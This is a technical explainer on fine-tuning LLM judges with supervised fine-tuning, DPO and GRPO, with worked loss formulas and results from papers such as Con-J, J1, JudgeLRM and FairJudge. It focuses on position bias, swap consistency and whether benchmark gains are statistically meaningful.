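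Wang and colleagues combined their constructed pairs with human-labelled ones in different proportions. The RewardBench score was 85.8 with five constructed pairs to every human-labelled one, 83.3 with two to one, 84.2 with one to one, and 85.8 with one to two. These scores show no clear trend, so differences of two points may be mostly chance. A more reliable way to decide whether to collect more data is to train on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them, with more than one random seed for each. If accuracy on held-out pairs has stopped rising by the halfway point, more of the same data is unlikely to help.

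## Training on good and bad judgements

Supervised fine-tuning gives a judge only judgements to copy. For the leap-year record, a right judgement might read "Answer A gives the wrong cause, so B is better", and a wrong one "Answer B gives the wrong cause, so A is better". Eight of the ten words are the same. A model that knows the wording but guesses the first letter at random has a loss of only 0.69 nats for the whole sentence, because the second letter follows from the first. Most of the fall in loss can therefore come from learning how judgements are worded. The judgement that is wrong here is right for other records, so the model learns to write both, and no example marks either as a mistake.

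The two main remedies are direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of one good and one bad judgement, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares judgements the model writes during training.

### The DPO loss

For a judging prompt p with a good judgement j⁺ and a bad one j⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(j⁺|p) / π₀(j⁺|p)] − β log [π(j⁻|p) / π₀(j⁻|p)] )

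- π(j|p) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole judgement j.
- π₀(j|p) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, so each fraction measures how much likelier the judgement has become.
- β sets how far the model must move from the frozen copy to satisfy the loss. A common value is 0.1.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

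Before training, both fractions are 1, the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the good judgement becomes e¹⁰ times likelier and the bad one e¹⁰ times less likely, then with β at 0.1 the difference is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. In a judgement of 200 tokens, this takes an average shift of only about 5% per token. With β at 1, a tenth of the change in log probability would give the same loss, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

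If the two judgements begin with the same words, those words add the same amount to both terms and cancel out. The training signal therefore comes from where the judgements differ, a signal that imitation doesn't provide.

However, the loss depends only on the difference, so it also falls if the good judgement becomes half as likely while the bad one becomes a hundred times less likely. Many recipes therefore add some of the ordinary imitation loss on the good judgement.

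### How Con-J makes its pairs

Preference records contain good and bad answers, but DPO for a judge needs good and bad judgements. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, had the base model write both kinds for their judge, Con-J. The base model was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and the procedure for each record was:

1. The model judges the pair eight times, with enough randomness for the judgements to differ.
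2. A program sorts the judgements by whether the verdict matches the label. Judgements without a clear verdict go with the wrong ones.
3. It combines right and wrong judgements into as many as four training pairs.
4. The model judges the record twice more with a hint. One prompt names the truly better answer as better and asks for the reasons, and the other does the same for the worse answer. This gives one more pair.

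The hints matter because the model's repeated judgements of a record often agree. If it is right on 90% of its attempts, all eight will be right 43% of the time, leaving no wrong judgement to contrast with the right ones. If it is wrong every time, only a hint can get a right judgement from it.

Ye and colleagues trained separate judges on three private datasets, each with 50,000 to 120,000 human preferences. The scalar reward model started from the same Qwen checkpoint and was trained on the same preferences, but it outputs only a number. The table gives accuracy in percent; random guessing would score 50.

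| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of right judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Con-J gained between 8 and 22 points over its base model, while imitation gained less than two. Con-J's lead over the reward model is statistically significant only for creative writing. A 7-billion-parameter model can evidently learn this much from the preferences whether it is trained with DPO or as a reward model, and the advantage of DPO is that the judge also writes reasons.

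The Self-Taught Evaluator was also trained to imitate only correct judgements and improved far more, though it started from a much larger model.

The reasons improved less than the verdicts. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate judgements from five stages of training. The reasons became more correct as training went on, but agreed less often with the verdict that followed. In one example, the problem was to find how much of a 2,000-metre line soldiers must lay on each of the last two days, after laying 350 metres a day for three days. The first answer was 700 metres and the second, correctly, was 475. Con-J picked the second, but the reasons it gave described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the arithmetic error. Like the Self-Taught Evaluator's filter, Con-J's sorting checks only the verdict.

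### GRPO and the group-relative advantage

GRPO needs no stored judgements. At each step the current model writes a group of judgements for one prompt, and a program gives each a reward r, in the simplest case 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage of judgement i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + η)

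where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Groups of four give:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It reinforces a correct judgement more strongly when correct judgements are rare. If the model judges a pair correctly every time or incorrectly every time, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

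The quantity that GRPO maximises is the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here ρᵢ is the judgement's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip removes the incentive to keep changing a judgement's probability once this ratio is far enough from 1. If ε is 0.2, there is no further gain from raising a good judgement's probability once it is 20% more likely than before. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

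Many groups can be wasted because their rewards are identical. If the model is right on 90% of its attempts at a pair, this happens in about 66% of groups of four. Position bias causes a worse version of this problem. A judge that always picks the first answer gets rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 when the better answer comes first and 0, 0, 0, 0 when it comes second. If each order forms its own group, neither group produces any correction, although the judge has ignored both answers. Con-J's hints would still supply a correct judgement to learn from.

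### What reinforcement learning adds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on JudgeLM's 100,000 examples, whose labels are GPT-4's scores for two answers. Their reward has several parts:

- Format: +1 for a readable output, and a penalty of 0.5 or 1 otherwise.
- Ranking: +2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as GPT-4's, and −1.5 if they don't.
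- Closeness: +1 for exactly the same scores, or +0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2.
- Confidence: +0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

If GPT-4 scored two answers 4 and 8, a judge that scores them 3 and 8 earns 3.8 points, one that scores them 5 and 6 earns 3, and one that scores them 8 and 4 loses half a point. The researchers also trained the same models on the same data by supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels, in percent.

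| Judge | JudgeLM test set (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM test set (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base model | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 3B after supervised fine-tuning | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| 3B after GRPO | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| 7B after GRPO | 83.7 | 78.3 |

On data like the training set, GRPO was barely better than imitation. On PandaLM's human labels, it was ahead by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B, so GRPO seems to generalize better. Part of the gain over the base model involves ties, since the 7B judge's lead shrinks from 14.3 points to 9.1 without them.

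Some of JudgeLRM's advantage over the supervised judge may come from the order of its output and not from reinforcement learning. JudgeLRM reasons before it scores, while a sample output from the supervised judge starts with its scores, "5,5", and then explains them.

Chen and colleagues describe JudgeLRM as more balanced than the untrained Qwen. This is true of its consistency, but its remaining position bias is slightly larger and favours the second slot instead of the first. In a swap test on JudgeLM data, JudgeLRM's position consistency was 84.5%, compared with 77.1% for Qwen. Qwen picked the first slot in both orders on 13.0% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 9.9%. For JudgeLRM, the figures were 5.4% and 10.1%, and the signed position effect went from +3.0 points to −4.7.

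Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, provide a cleaner comparison because their judges reason first under every training method listed here. They began by having each model imitate 707 judgements that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written for difficult records. For DPO, they trained a second model to write reasons for a verdict it is given, which does the same job as Con-J's hints. These are the scores on RewardBench after training on the HelpSteer2 preferences:

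| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Imitation of the 707 judgements | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Imitation of right judgements on HelpSteer2 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO plus imitation | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Training the models to imitate more right judgements did not help beyond the first 707, but also training on wrong ones clearly improved both models. Dropping the imitation term from the DPO recipe lowered Llama's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 0.8. The difference between DPO and GRPO deserves little weight because it is small and the paper prints identical rows of results under different method names in several places.

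A larger difference appears in a test by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*. They compared their GRPO judge with EvalPlanner, which had two rounds of DPO on the same 22,000 pairs. At 8 billion parameters, consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench* was 32.3% for the base Llama, 30.2% after DPO and 42.0% after GRPO. On RewardBench the scores were 69.5, 83.0 and 85.7. At 70 billion parameters DPO was slightly ahead on RewardBench, 93.8 to 93.3, and GRPO led by 3.4 points on *JudgeBench*, or 12 of its 350 pairs. (These J1 judges trained without its additional reward for being right in both orders.)

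One of J1's side experiments suggests how noisy benchmark scores are. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, which should change almost nothing under the standard advantage formula. Rewards of 1, 1, −1, −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0. Only outputs with no readable verdict could make a difference. Yet the retrained 8B judge scored 2.9 points higher on *JudgeBench* and 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs. If two nearly equivalent runs can differ this much, a three-point lead on a small benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better.

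*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested a counting task, not judging. It compared GRPO with training the model to imitate its own correct outputs, using the same prompts and the same automatic check for both. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher, and repeating the imitation for three rounds closed about 30% of the largest gap. The study covered only one artificial task and one small model, but its results, like Think-J's, suggest that training on correct examples alone misses some of the possible improvement.

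### When DPO comes after instruction tuning

DPO added much less in an experiment from October 2026. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, measured two Qwen3 models before training, after supervised fine-tuning on JudgeLM's data, and again after DPO on Chatbot Arena votes. They also ran the three stages on a private task where the judge marks cases as critical or not. Accuracy in percent was:

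| Model and test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, human votes on MT-Bench | 56.5 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| 14B, human votes on MT-Bench | 61.2 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| 8B, private task | 49.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 14B, private task | 30.4 | 87.1 | 86.9 |

Accuracy moved by less than half a point in the last step. (The 14B base model gave nearly the same verdict to every private case, so its huge first gain came largely from losing a default.)

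These judges output a single token, which probably explains much of the result. With only two possible verdicts, A and B, and A correct, the imitation loss can be rewritten as

−log π(A) = −log σ( log [π(A)/π(B)] )

and the DPO loss as

−log σ( β { log [π(A)/π(B)] − log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] } )

When a judge answers only A or B and A is correct, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both raise the odds of A against B. DPO only rescales these odds and measures them relative to the starting model. An example of the right verdict already shows which verdict is wrong, so a separate bad example adds no information. Adding a third verdict for ties changes this only slightly. A written judgement can go wrong in many ways, so a bad example can show the model an error that the good example doesn't reveal.

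The DPO step also made only one pass over the data, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for supervised fine-tuning. VERA's own method starts from the same supervised judges and uses the same Arena votes, but it uses a higher learning rate, directly penalizes verdicts the judge had previously got wrong, and replays some old examples. It reached 66.7% and 67.7% on the MT-Bench votes, so the judges could learn more from the Arena data than they did with DPO.

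DPO barely changed the judges' MT-Bench score, but it raised their accuracy on the adversarial part of LLMBar by 3.6 and 2.1 points. It lowered their accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 5.4 and 5.8 points.

DPO can give very different results when it starts from an untuned model, as it did for a legal judge. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and DPO using the same data and settings. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores on two legal tests by 3.5 and 1.9 points, and DPO raised them by 15.9 and 35.3. The shared settings may have suited DPO better, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Con-J and Think-J's DPO judges had also trained on few or no judging examples before DPO, whereas the judges in VERA had already trained on about 100,000.

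### A company's result with gpt-oss-120b

*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports a February 2026 test by Together AI, which sells fine-tuning and hosting for open models. The company split RewardBench 2 into about 1,500 examples for training and 297 for testing, and made 5,407 preference pairs from the training examples. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 57.91% to 62.63%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.62% without tuning.

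The tuned gpt-oss-120b got 186 of 297 items right and GPT-5.2 got 183. That three-item lead cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test. Even if the models had differed on only three items, all in favour of gpt-oss-120b, the statistic would be (3 − 1)²/3 = 1.33, below the 3.84 needed. The 95% Wilson interval for the tuned model's score runs from 57.0% to 67.9%. The data are consistent with the tuned model being somewhat better than GPT-5.2, equal to it or somewhat worse.

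The gain of 14 items over the untuned gpt-oss-120b has better support, but it would be significant only if no more than 44 items changed between right and wrong. Another open model, Qwen3 235B, scored 186 before any tuning and 182 after DPO on the same pairs, a drop that is also within the noise. Someone choosing a judge from these results could have matched the tuned gpt-oss-120b's score by using the untuned Qwen3 235B.

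The ranking also depends on how ties are scored. Together AI judged each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which received no credit. The untuned Qwen3 beats GPT-5.2 under that rule, but GPT-5.2 would lead by 73.6% to 70.7% if ties received half credit, because it had more ties (71 to 48) and fewer outright errors.

A more basic reservation is that the method is ordinary DPO for writing better answers, with the hope that the skill carries over to judging. In the sample training pair, the input is a user's question about flashing lights on a laptop, with no request to compare anything. The preferred output is a correct answer and the other is a wrong one. The skill may carry over a little, as SELF-JUDGE's small gain from learning to write the winning answers suggests, but the experiment provides little evidence about DPO on good and bad judgements.

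### When each method is worth its cost

Supervised fine-tuning takes the least compute and may be enough for a judge that outputs only a verdict. It is also still used to train judges that write reasons. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes a family of judges trained on 2.5 million samples through repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on judgements that passed a filter.

DPO makes sense for a judge that writes reasons and still makes many mistakes. Its pairs can also target more than the verdict. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* uses separate kinds of pairs for writing useful critiques, reaching correct verdicts and recognising what makes an answer good or bad. Making Con-J's pairs takes ten judgements per record, about as much generation as one pass of GRPO with groups of ten, but the pairs can be stored, checked by hand and reused with another β or learning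 rate. They can become outdated, because they contain the mistakes of the model that wrote them and the judge may make different ones after training. Refreshing them helped only a little in Think-J, where three rounds left the score on HelpSteer2 unchanged at 83.2 and raised it from 77.3 to 78.9 on another dataset.

GRPO always trains on the current model's mistakes, but it has to generate new judgements throughout the run. One pass over 22,000 pairs in both orders, with groups of eight judgements and 500 tokens per judgement, generates 176 million tokens, and each new setting requires generating them again. JudgeLRM used eight A100 graphics processors to train its 7B model. This much computation is easiest to justify when judging requires reasoning and the labels are reliable. In JudgeLRM's results, GRPO had no lead over imitation on office tasks, where 7% of the pairs needed reasoning according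 to a model's ratings, but it led by 4.5 F1 points on entertainment tasks, where 29% did. Each category had fewer than 200 pairs, so this is only suggestive. Some recipes, such as FairJudge's, use different methods in successive stages.

A small trial before training can help with the decision. The base model judges a few hundred training records eight times each, in both orders, and a program counts how often the eight verdicts are all correct, all wrong or mixed. Records with mixed verdicts suit both DPO and GRPO. If the verdicts are all wrong for most records, GRPO will have little to reinforce, and the judge first needs hints or a teacher's judgements. If they are all correct for most records, harder records will probably help more than a different training method.

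## Turning consistency into training examples

Some of a judge's errors can be found without labels, because its verdicts contradict each other. The judge may choose a different answer when the two answers switch positions, or score one answer higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. It may also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each case, at least one verdict must be wrong. A program can find these contradictions, so researchers have used them to make training examples and rewards.

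A swap leaves the better answer the same but changes its letter. In the leap-year example, the false explanation came first, so the correct verdict was B. With the sound explanation first, the correct verdict is A. If +1 stands for a win by the first answer, −1 for a win by the second and 0 for a tie, the rule in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* is

J(Q, A₁, A₂) = −J(Q, A₂, A₁)

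A consistent judge should change its letter when the two answers swap places, which is easy to get backwards in code. A check for matching letters would give a perfect score to a judge that always picks A. If a training set includes each pair in both orders but keeps the original letter, half of its labels will be wrong.

### Swapped copies

The simplest method is to add a copy of each training example with the two answers in reverse order. Zhu and colleagues did this for JudgeLM. They took 105,000 questions and instructions from public datasets and collected answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored randomly chosen pairs of answers and explained its scores, at a cost of about $4,000. They used 100,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. To make a reversed copy, a program swaps the answers and their scores and changes the answer numbers in the explanation.

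They tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on only 3,500 examples. Adding swapped copies raised its position consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share of pairs on which it picked the first answer shown in both orders fell from 19.8% to 15.3%, and the share on which it picked the second in both orders fell from 6.7% to 5.8%. Agreement with the test labels rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. That gain of 32 correct verdicts out of 5,000 would be statistically significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 250 verdicts had switched between right and wrong.

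A small gain in accuracy is normal. A judge that chooses by position is already right in one of the two orders, so even if three quarters of the newly consistent verdicts were correct, single-verdict accuracy would rise by only about 1.4 points. Training the same judge on more data had a similar effect on consistency and a larger one on accuracy, with 10,000 examples and no swapped copies producing 78.3% consistency and 78.9% agreement. Swapped copies are still useful because they need no new labels.

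The judge's lean towards the first slot probably didn't come from its teacher, GPT-4. On the same test, GPT-4 picked the first slot in both orders on 6.1% of pairs and the second on 8.1%, a slight lean towards the second. The judge's lean may have come from its base model, Vicuna, but Zhu and colleagues could not measure Vicuna's position bias because Vicuna-13B, before it was trained as a judge, failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the questions. Their results therefore show the effect of adding swapped copies to the training data, but not how the fine-tuned judge's position bias compares with the base model's.

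JudgeLM has two other augmentations, both involving reference answers. In "reference support", GPT-4 judges each pair again with a reference answer in the prompt, and JudgeLM trains on these judgements. A judge trained and tested with references reached 81.2% consistency, more than swapped copies achieved. But when a judge trained without references was tested with them, its consistency fell to 67.8%, and it picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 29.4% of pairs. An unfamiliar prompt can evidently increase position bias. "Reference drop" addresses this by removing the reference from randomly chosen examples, so that the judge trains on both formats. A judge trained this way had 77.1% consistency without references and 81.2% with them.

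Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, found a different pattern. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences and some specially made pairs, once with a swapped copy of every comparison and once without. In a third comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their 8B J1 judge on each pair once, in a random order, and another on each pair in both orders. They tested both versions on *JudgeBench* and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. All figures in the table are percentages, and accuracy is averaged over both orders for all but JudgeLM.

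| Judge and test | Accuracy without copies | Accuracy with copies | Consistency without copies | Consistency with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B, its own test set | 75.9 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| OffsetBias 8B, LLMBar | 76.4 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| OffsetBias 8B, HHH Alignment | 88.5 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B, MT-Bench | 78.7 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.0 | 58.8 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
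| J1 8B, *JudgeBench* | 53.9 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 72.3 |

With OffsetBias, the copies raised accuracy on all three tests but did not significantly improve agreement between the orders. The fall on HHH Alignment, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, was only seven of 221 pairs.

Much of the difference from JudgeLM probably comes from how consistent the judges were without swapped copies. The OffsetBias judge was already consistent on 88% to 93% of pairs, so there were few inconsistencies for the copies to correct. OffsetBias used more than 268,000 examples, while the JudgeLM ablation used 3,500, and JudgeLM also found that consistency rose with more data and with larger models.

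It is harder to explain why accuracy rose in one case and hardly at all in the other. The copies double the number of examples, which may help in itself. Training in which position never predicts the label may also help most with LLMBar's misleading answers. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and in J1's side experiment, two nearly equivalent runs differed by several points on small tests, so the five-point gain on LLMBar may be partly due to chance.

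J1's comparison comes closest to testing the copies themselves, because its baseline already used a random order. On PPE Correctness, the larger of its two tests, showing the judge every pair in both orders made almost no difference, so random ordering may provide most of the benefit when there is plenty of data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports stable verdicts from the judge Rubric-ARM, whose training randomises the order when collecting rewards. On one instruction-following test, changing the order moved the score of an older judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points. The two judges differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of random ordering.

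Experiments on search models give stronger evidence that training data can set the direction of a position bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models to find documents that answer a query. Some training sets always had the relevant passage at the beginning of the document, others always in the middle, and others always at the end. All eight models came to favour the position used in their training data. BERT, an early language model, scored 53% lower on its worst position than on its best after training on passages at the end, but only 14% lower after training on a balanced mix of positions. Search models do not compare two answers, so this is only an analogy, but the controlled experiment supports balancing positions in a judge's training data.

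### Verdicts that survive a swap

Swapped copies still need a label for each pair. A base model can provide these labels by judging unlabelled pairs in both orders, with a program keeping only the pairs for which the model picks the same answer both times. Each kept pair gives one training example labelled A and one labelled B, so the two labels are equally common.

In the 200-pair example, this filter would keep 90 pairs, 70 labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in training, but mistakes that the model repeats when the answers swap places are unlikely to be random. For instance, a model that prefers longer answers will pick the longer one in both orders. The filter also drops the other 110 pairs, including the 100 on which the model picked the same slot in both orders and most needs correction.

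Voting has the same weakness if the answers appear in the same order for every vote. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a teacher model judges each pair eight times, and the pair stays if at least five judgements agree. With two possible verdicts, random verdicts would pass 73% of the time, because only a four-to-four split fails. A later step keeps the judgements with the highest confidence, which should remove many such cases. But the algorithm draws all eight judgements from the same input, so a teacher that always picks the first answer would pass every time, with full confidence. The paper still relies on the vote to deal with the teacher's remaining position preference.

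The filter can also check the model's choices against labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes judges for images and text that learn from their own reasoning. The researchers construct pairs in which one answer should be worse, have the model judge each pair in both orders, and keep a pair only if the model is right both times. Applied to the 200 pairs, this would keep the 70 correct ones and drop the 20 consistent errors. It is also stricter than checking one order, since a random guess passes one check half the time and both checks a quarter of the time. However, this method still depends on correct labels and still drops hard pairs.

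A judge can also contradict itself when the criteria change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, used this to make training pairs for DPO. Their method, ConsJudge, works as follows for each question:

1. The model sees several answers and a reference answer, and picks the best and the worst with reasons.
2. It does this eight times, under prompts with different combinations of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the reference.
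3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, measures how similar each judgement is to the others.
4. DPO trains the model towards the judgement with the highest average similarity and away from the one with the lowest.

Neither a person nor a stronger model labels the judgements. However, if most of the eight judgements share a mistake, the one without it may become the bad example. The similarity score also covers the whole text of a judgement, so typical wording can raise the score even if the verdict is unusual.

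Liu and colleagues tested their judges by using them to train question-answering systems that look up documents before answering. When Llama-3-8B was both the judge and the system, the system's average score was 63.6 with the untrained judge and 65.7 with the ConsJudge version. When the system was MiniCPM, a smaller model, replacing the untrained judge with the ConsJudge version raised the score by 0.2 points for the Llama judge and 0.8 for a Qwen2.5-14B judge.

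Another measure was how often the judge's top-ranked answer was correct. Choosing the good and bad judgements at random, instead of by consistency, lowered this rate from 52.3% to 50.5% for Llama and from 53.6% to 53.3% for Qwen. Removing the reference answer from the prompt lowered it to 41.1% for Llama and 46.6% for Qwen. The consistency rule therefore helped, but including the reference answer helped far more.

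### A reward for being right in both orders

Reinforcement learning can use contradictions directly in the reward. If the reward depended only on consistency, a judge could get full reward by always choosing the longer answer. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided this by also requiring the judge to be right. They put both orders of each pair into the same training batch and gave a judgement a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both orders.

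This reward was used to train a separate 8B version of J1. The main 8B and 70B judges also trained on both orders, but they received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, regardless of their verdict in the other order. All of these judges trained on 22,000 constructed pairs. Most pairs contained an ordinary answer and one written for an altered question, and the rest contained a correct and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

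The paper gives the accuracy in each order and the share of pairs that the judge got right in both. Together these determine the share it got right in neither:

right in neither = 100% − accuracy in order 1 − accuracy in order 2 + right in both

On PPE Correctness, the results in percent are:

| 8B judge | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
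| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 30.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 54.4 |
| J1, reward for each correct verdict | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 | 58.8 |
| J1, reward only for both orders | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 58.3 |

With the ordinary reward, the judge was right in both orders on 8.9% more of the pairs than the base model, and the share it got right in neither order hardly changed. With the stricter reward, the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, but average accuracy also fell slightly. Compared with the ordinary reward, 4.8% more of the pairs were right in both orders and 5.8% more were right in neither.

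The reward itself is a likely explanation. If a judge picks the same slot in both orders of a pair, the ordinary reward gives it 1 for one order and 0 for the other, so it would lose the 1 if it became wrong in both. The stricter reward gives it 0 in either case, so training does not discourage it from becoming wrong in both orders. A mixed reward, with some credit for each correct verdict and a bonus for getting both right, would restore that penalty. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report testing one.

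On *JudgeBench*, the stricter reward led to 45.4% of pairs being judged correctly in both orders, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary reward. Average accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 57.3%. The first gain amounts to only 12 of the 350 pairs. No 70B judge was trained with the stricter reward, so its effect on a stronger judge is unknown.

*J4R* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that treats the two orders as equivalent starting points. The paper argues that ordinary training treats swapped copies as separate examples, with nothing connecting them. Pooling judgements from both orders can help correct a judge that always picks the first answer. If each order has its own group, all the judgements in a group get the same reward, so the judge gets no correction. If four judgements from each order form one group, the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, so training makes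 the wrong verdicts less likely. The paper reports that its method improves both consistency and accuracy.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge to avoid the effect of answer order. Training required no human scores, because the model scored the two answers in a preference pair separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score. At 8B, this judge ranked 53.8% of the PPE pairs correctly and gave equal scores on 9.4%, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%.

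The pointwise judge's ten-point lead comes almost entirely from how the results are counted. The pairwise figure gives no credit for a pair that the judge got right in only one order. Averaged over the two orders, the pairwise judge's accuracy is 58.3%, while the pointwise judge reaches 58.5% with half credit for equal scores. The pointwise judge was wrong on 36.8% of the pairs, and a swap test would catch none of those errors.

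### Agreement between scores and comparisons

Removing the second answer also removes the swap, but it allows a different check. If a judge gives answer X an 8 and answer Y a 6, it should prefer X when it sees the two together. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls a failure of this kind score–comparison inconsistency. (It also measures circular preferences, under the name of transitivity inconsistency.)

*FairJudge* includes an example in which DeepSeek-V3 judged two attempts to shorten a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe" who are trying to reduce waste. Both answers left out the global part. Scoring them separately, DeepSeek gave one an 8 because the omission was minor, and the other a 6 because it lost an important detail. In a direct comparison, it rated them a tie.

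The FairJudge judges are meant to reduce such contradictions, along with biases towards position, length and format. Their training set of 16,000 examples starts from JudgeLM's 100,000 records. The researchers grouped the records by topic, difficulty and winner, and sampled about 7,900 so that hard comparisons rose from 6% to 17% of the data. They removed records in which both answers were bad. They gave each remaining record a written rubric and reasons in addition to the verdict, and turned some records into both scoring and comparison examples.

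Training has three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow the rubric and to write its reasons before the verdict. In some examples the model has to write the rubric as well.
- DPO uses pairs of judgements on the same input, which may have a changed answer order, length or format. The good judgement comes from a stronger teacher and the bad one from the current judge or a weaker one.
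- GRPO rewards both scoring and comparing. The text describes this as a reward for agreement between the two modes, but the formula in the appendix is different.

In the formula, a comparison earns 2 points if the verdict matches the order of two reference scores, and 0 otherwise. A single score s earns

reward = max(0, 2 − |reference score − s|)

Other terms reward short outputs that match the reference verdict or score. None of them compares the judge's own scores with its comparisons. Scoring and comparison should still become more consistent with each other, because both are trained to match the same references. This has an advantage over rewarding agreement, since a judge that scores the wrong answer higher and then picks it in a comparison gets no reward for the comparison.

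The 8B judge started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a chat model that handles images as well as text. The table shows agreement with the reference verdicts, in percent, for the full judge and for versions that skipped one stage:

| Model | PandaLM test set (human labels) | JudgeLM test set | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
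| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The 7.2-point gain on human labels is the most useful result because those labels come from outside the training data. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of win and to ties, rose much more, from 54.1 to 72.2. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from ties, which make up only about a tenth of that test set.

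Skipping any one stage lowered agreement by 1.1 to 2.8 points on the first two tests. Supervised fine-tuning mattered most there, but because the PandaLM set has only about 1,000 pairs, the stages' order of importance could easily change in another run. On FairJudge's own benchmark, the two-stage versions had macro-F1 scores between 57.9 and 59.7, about the same as the base model's 59.5, while the full judge reached 67.6. The paper does not explain why adding the third stage, whichever it is, makes such a difference.

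Agreement between the two modes rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so scores and comparisons still conflicted in more than a third of cases. The paper reports this figure only for the finished judge, not for the versions that skipped a stage, so it is unclear whether the GRPO stage, which was meant to improve agreement, caused the gain. The paper also reports no swap test, so it is unclear how much the position bias changed.

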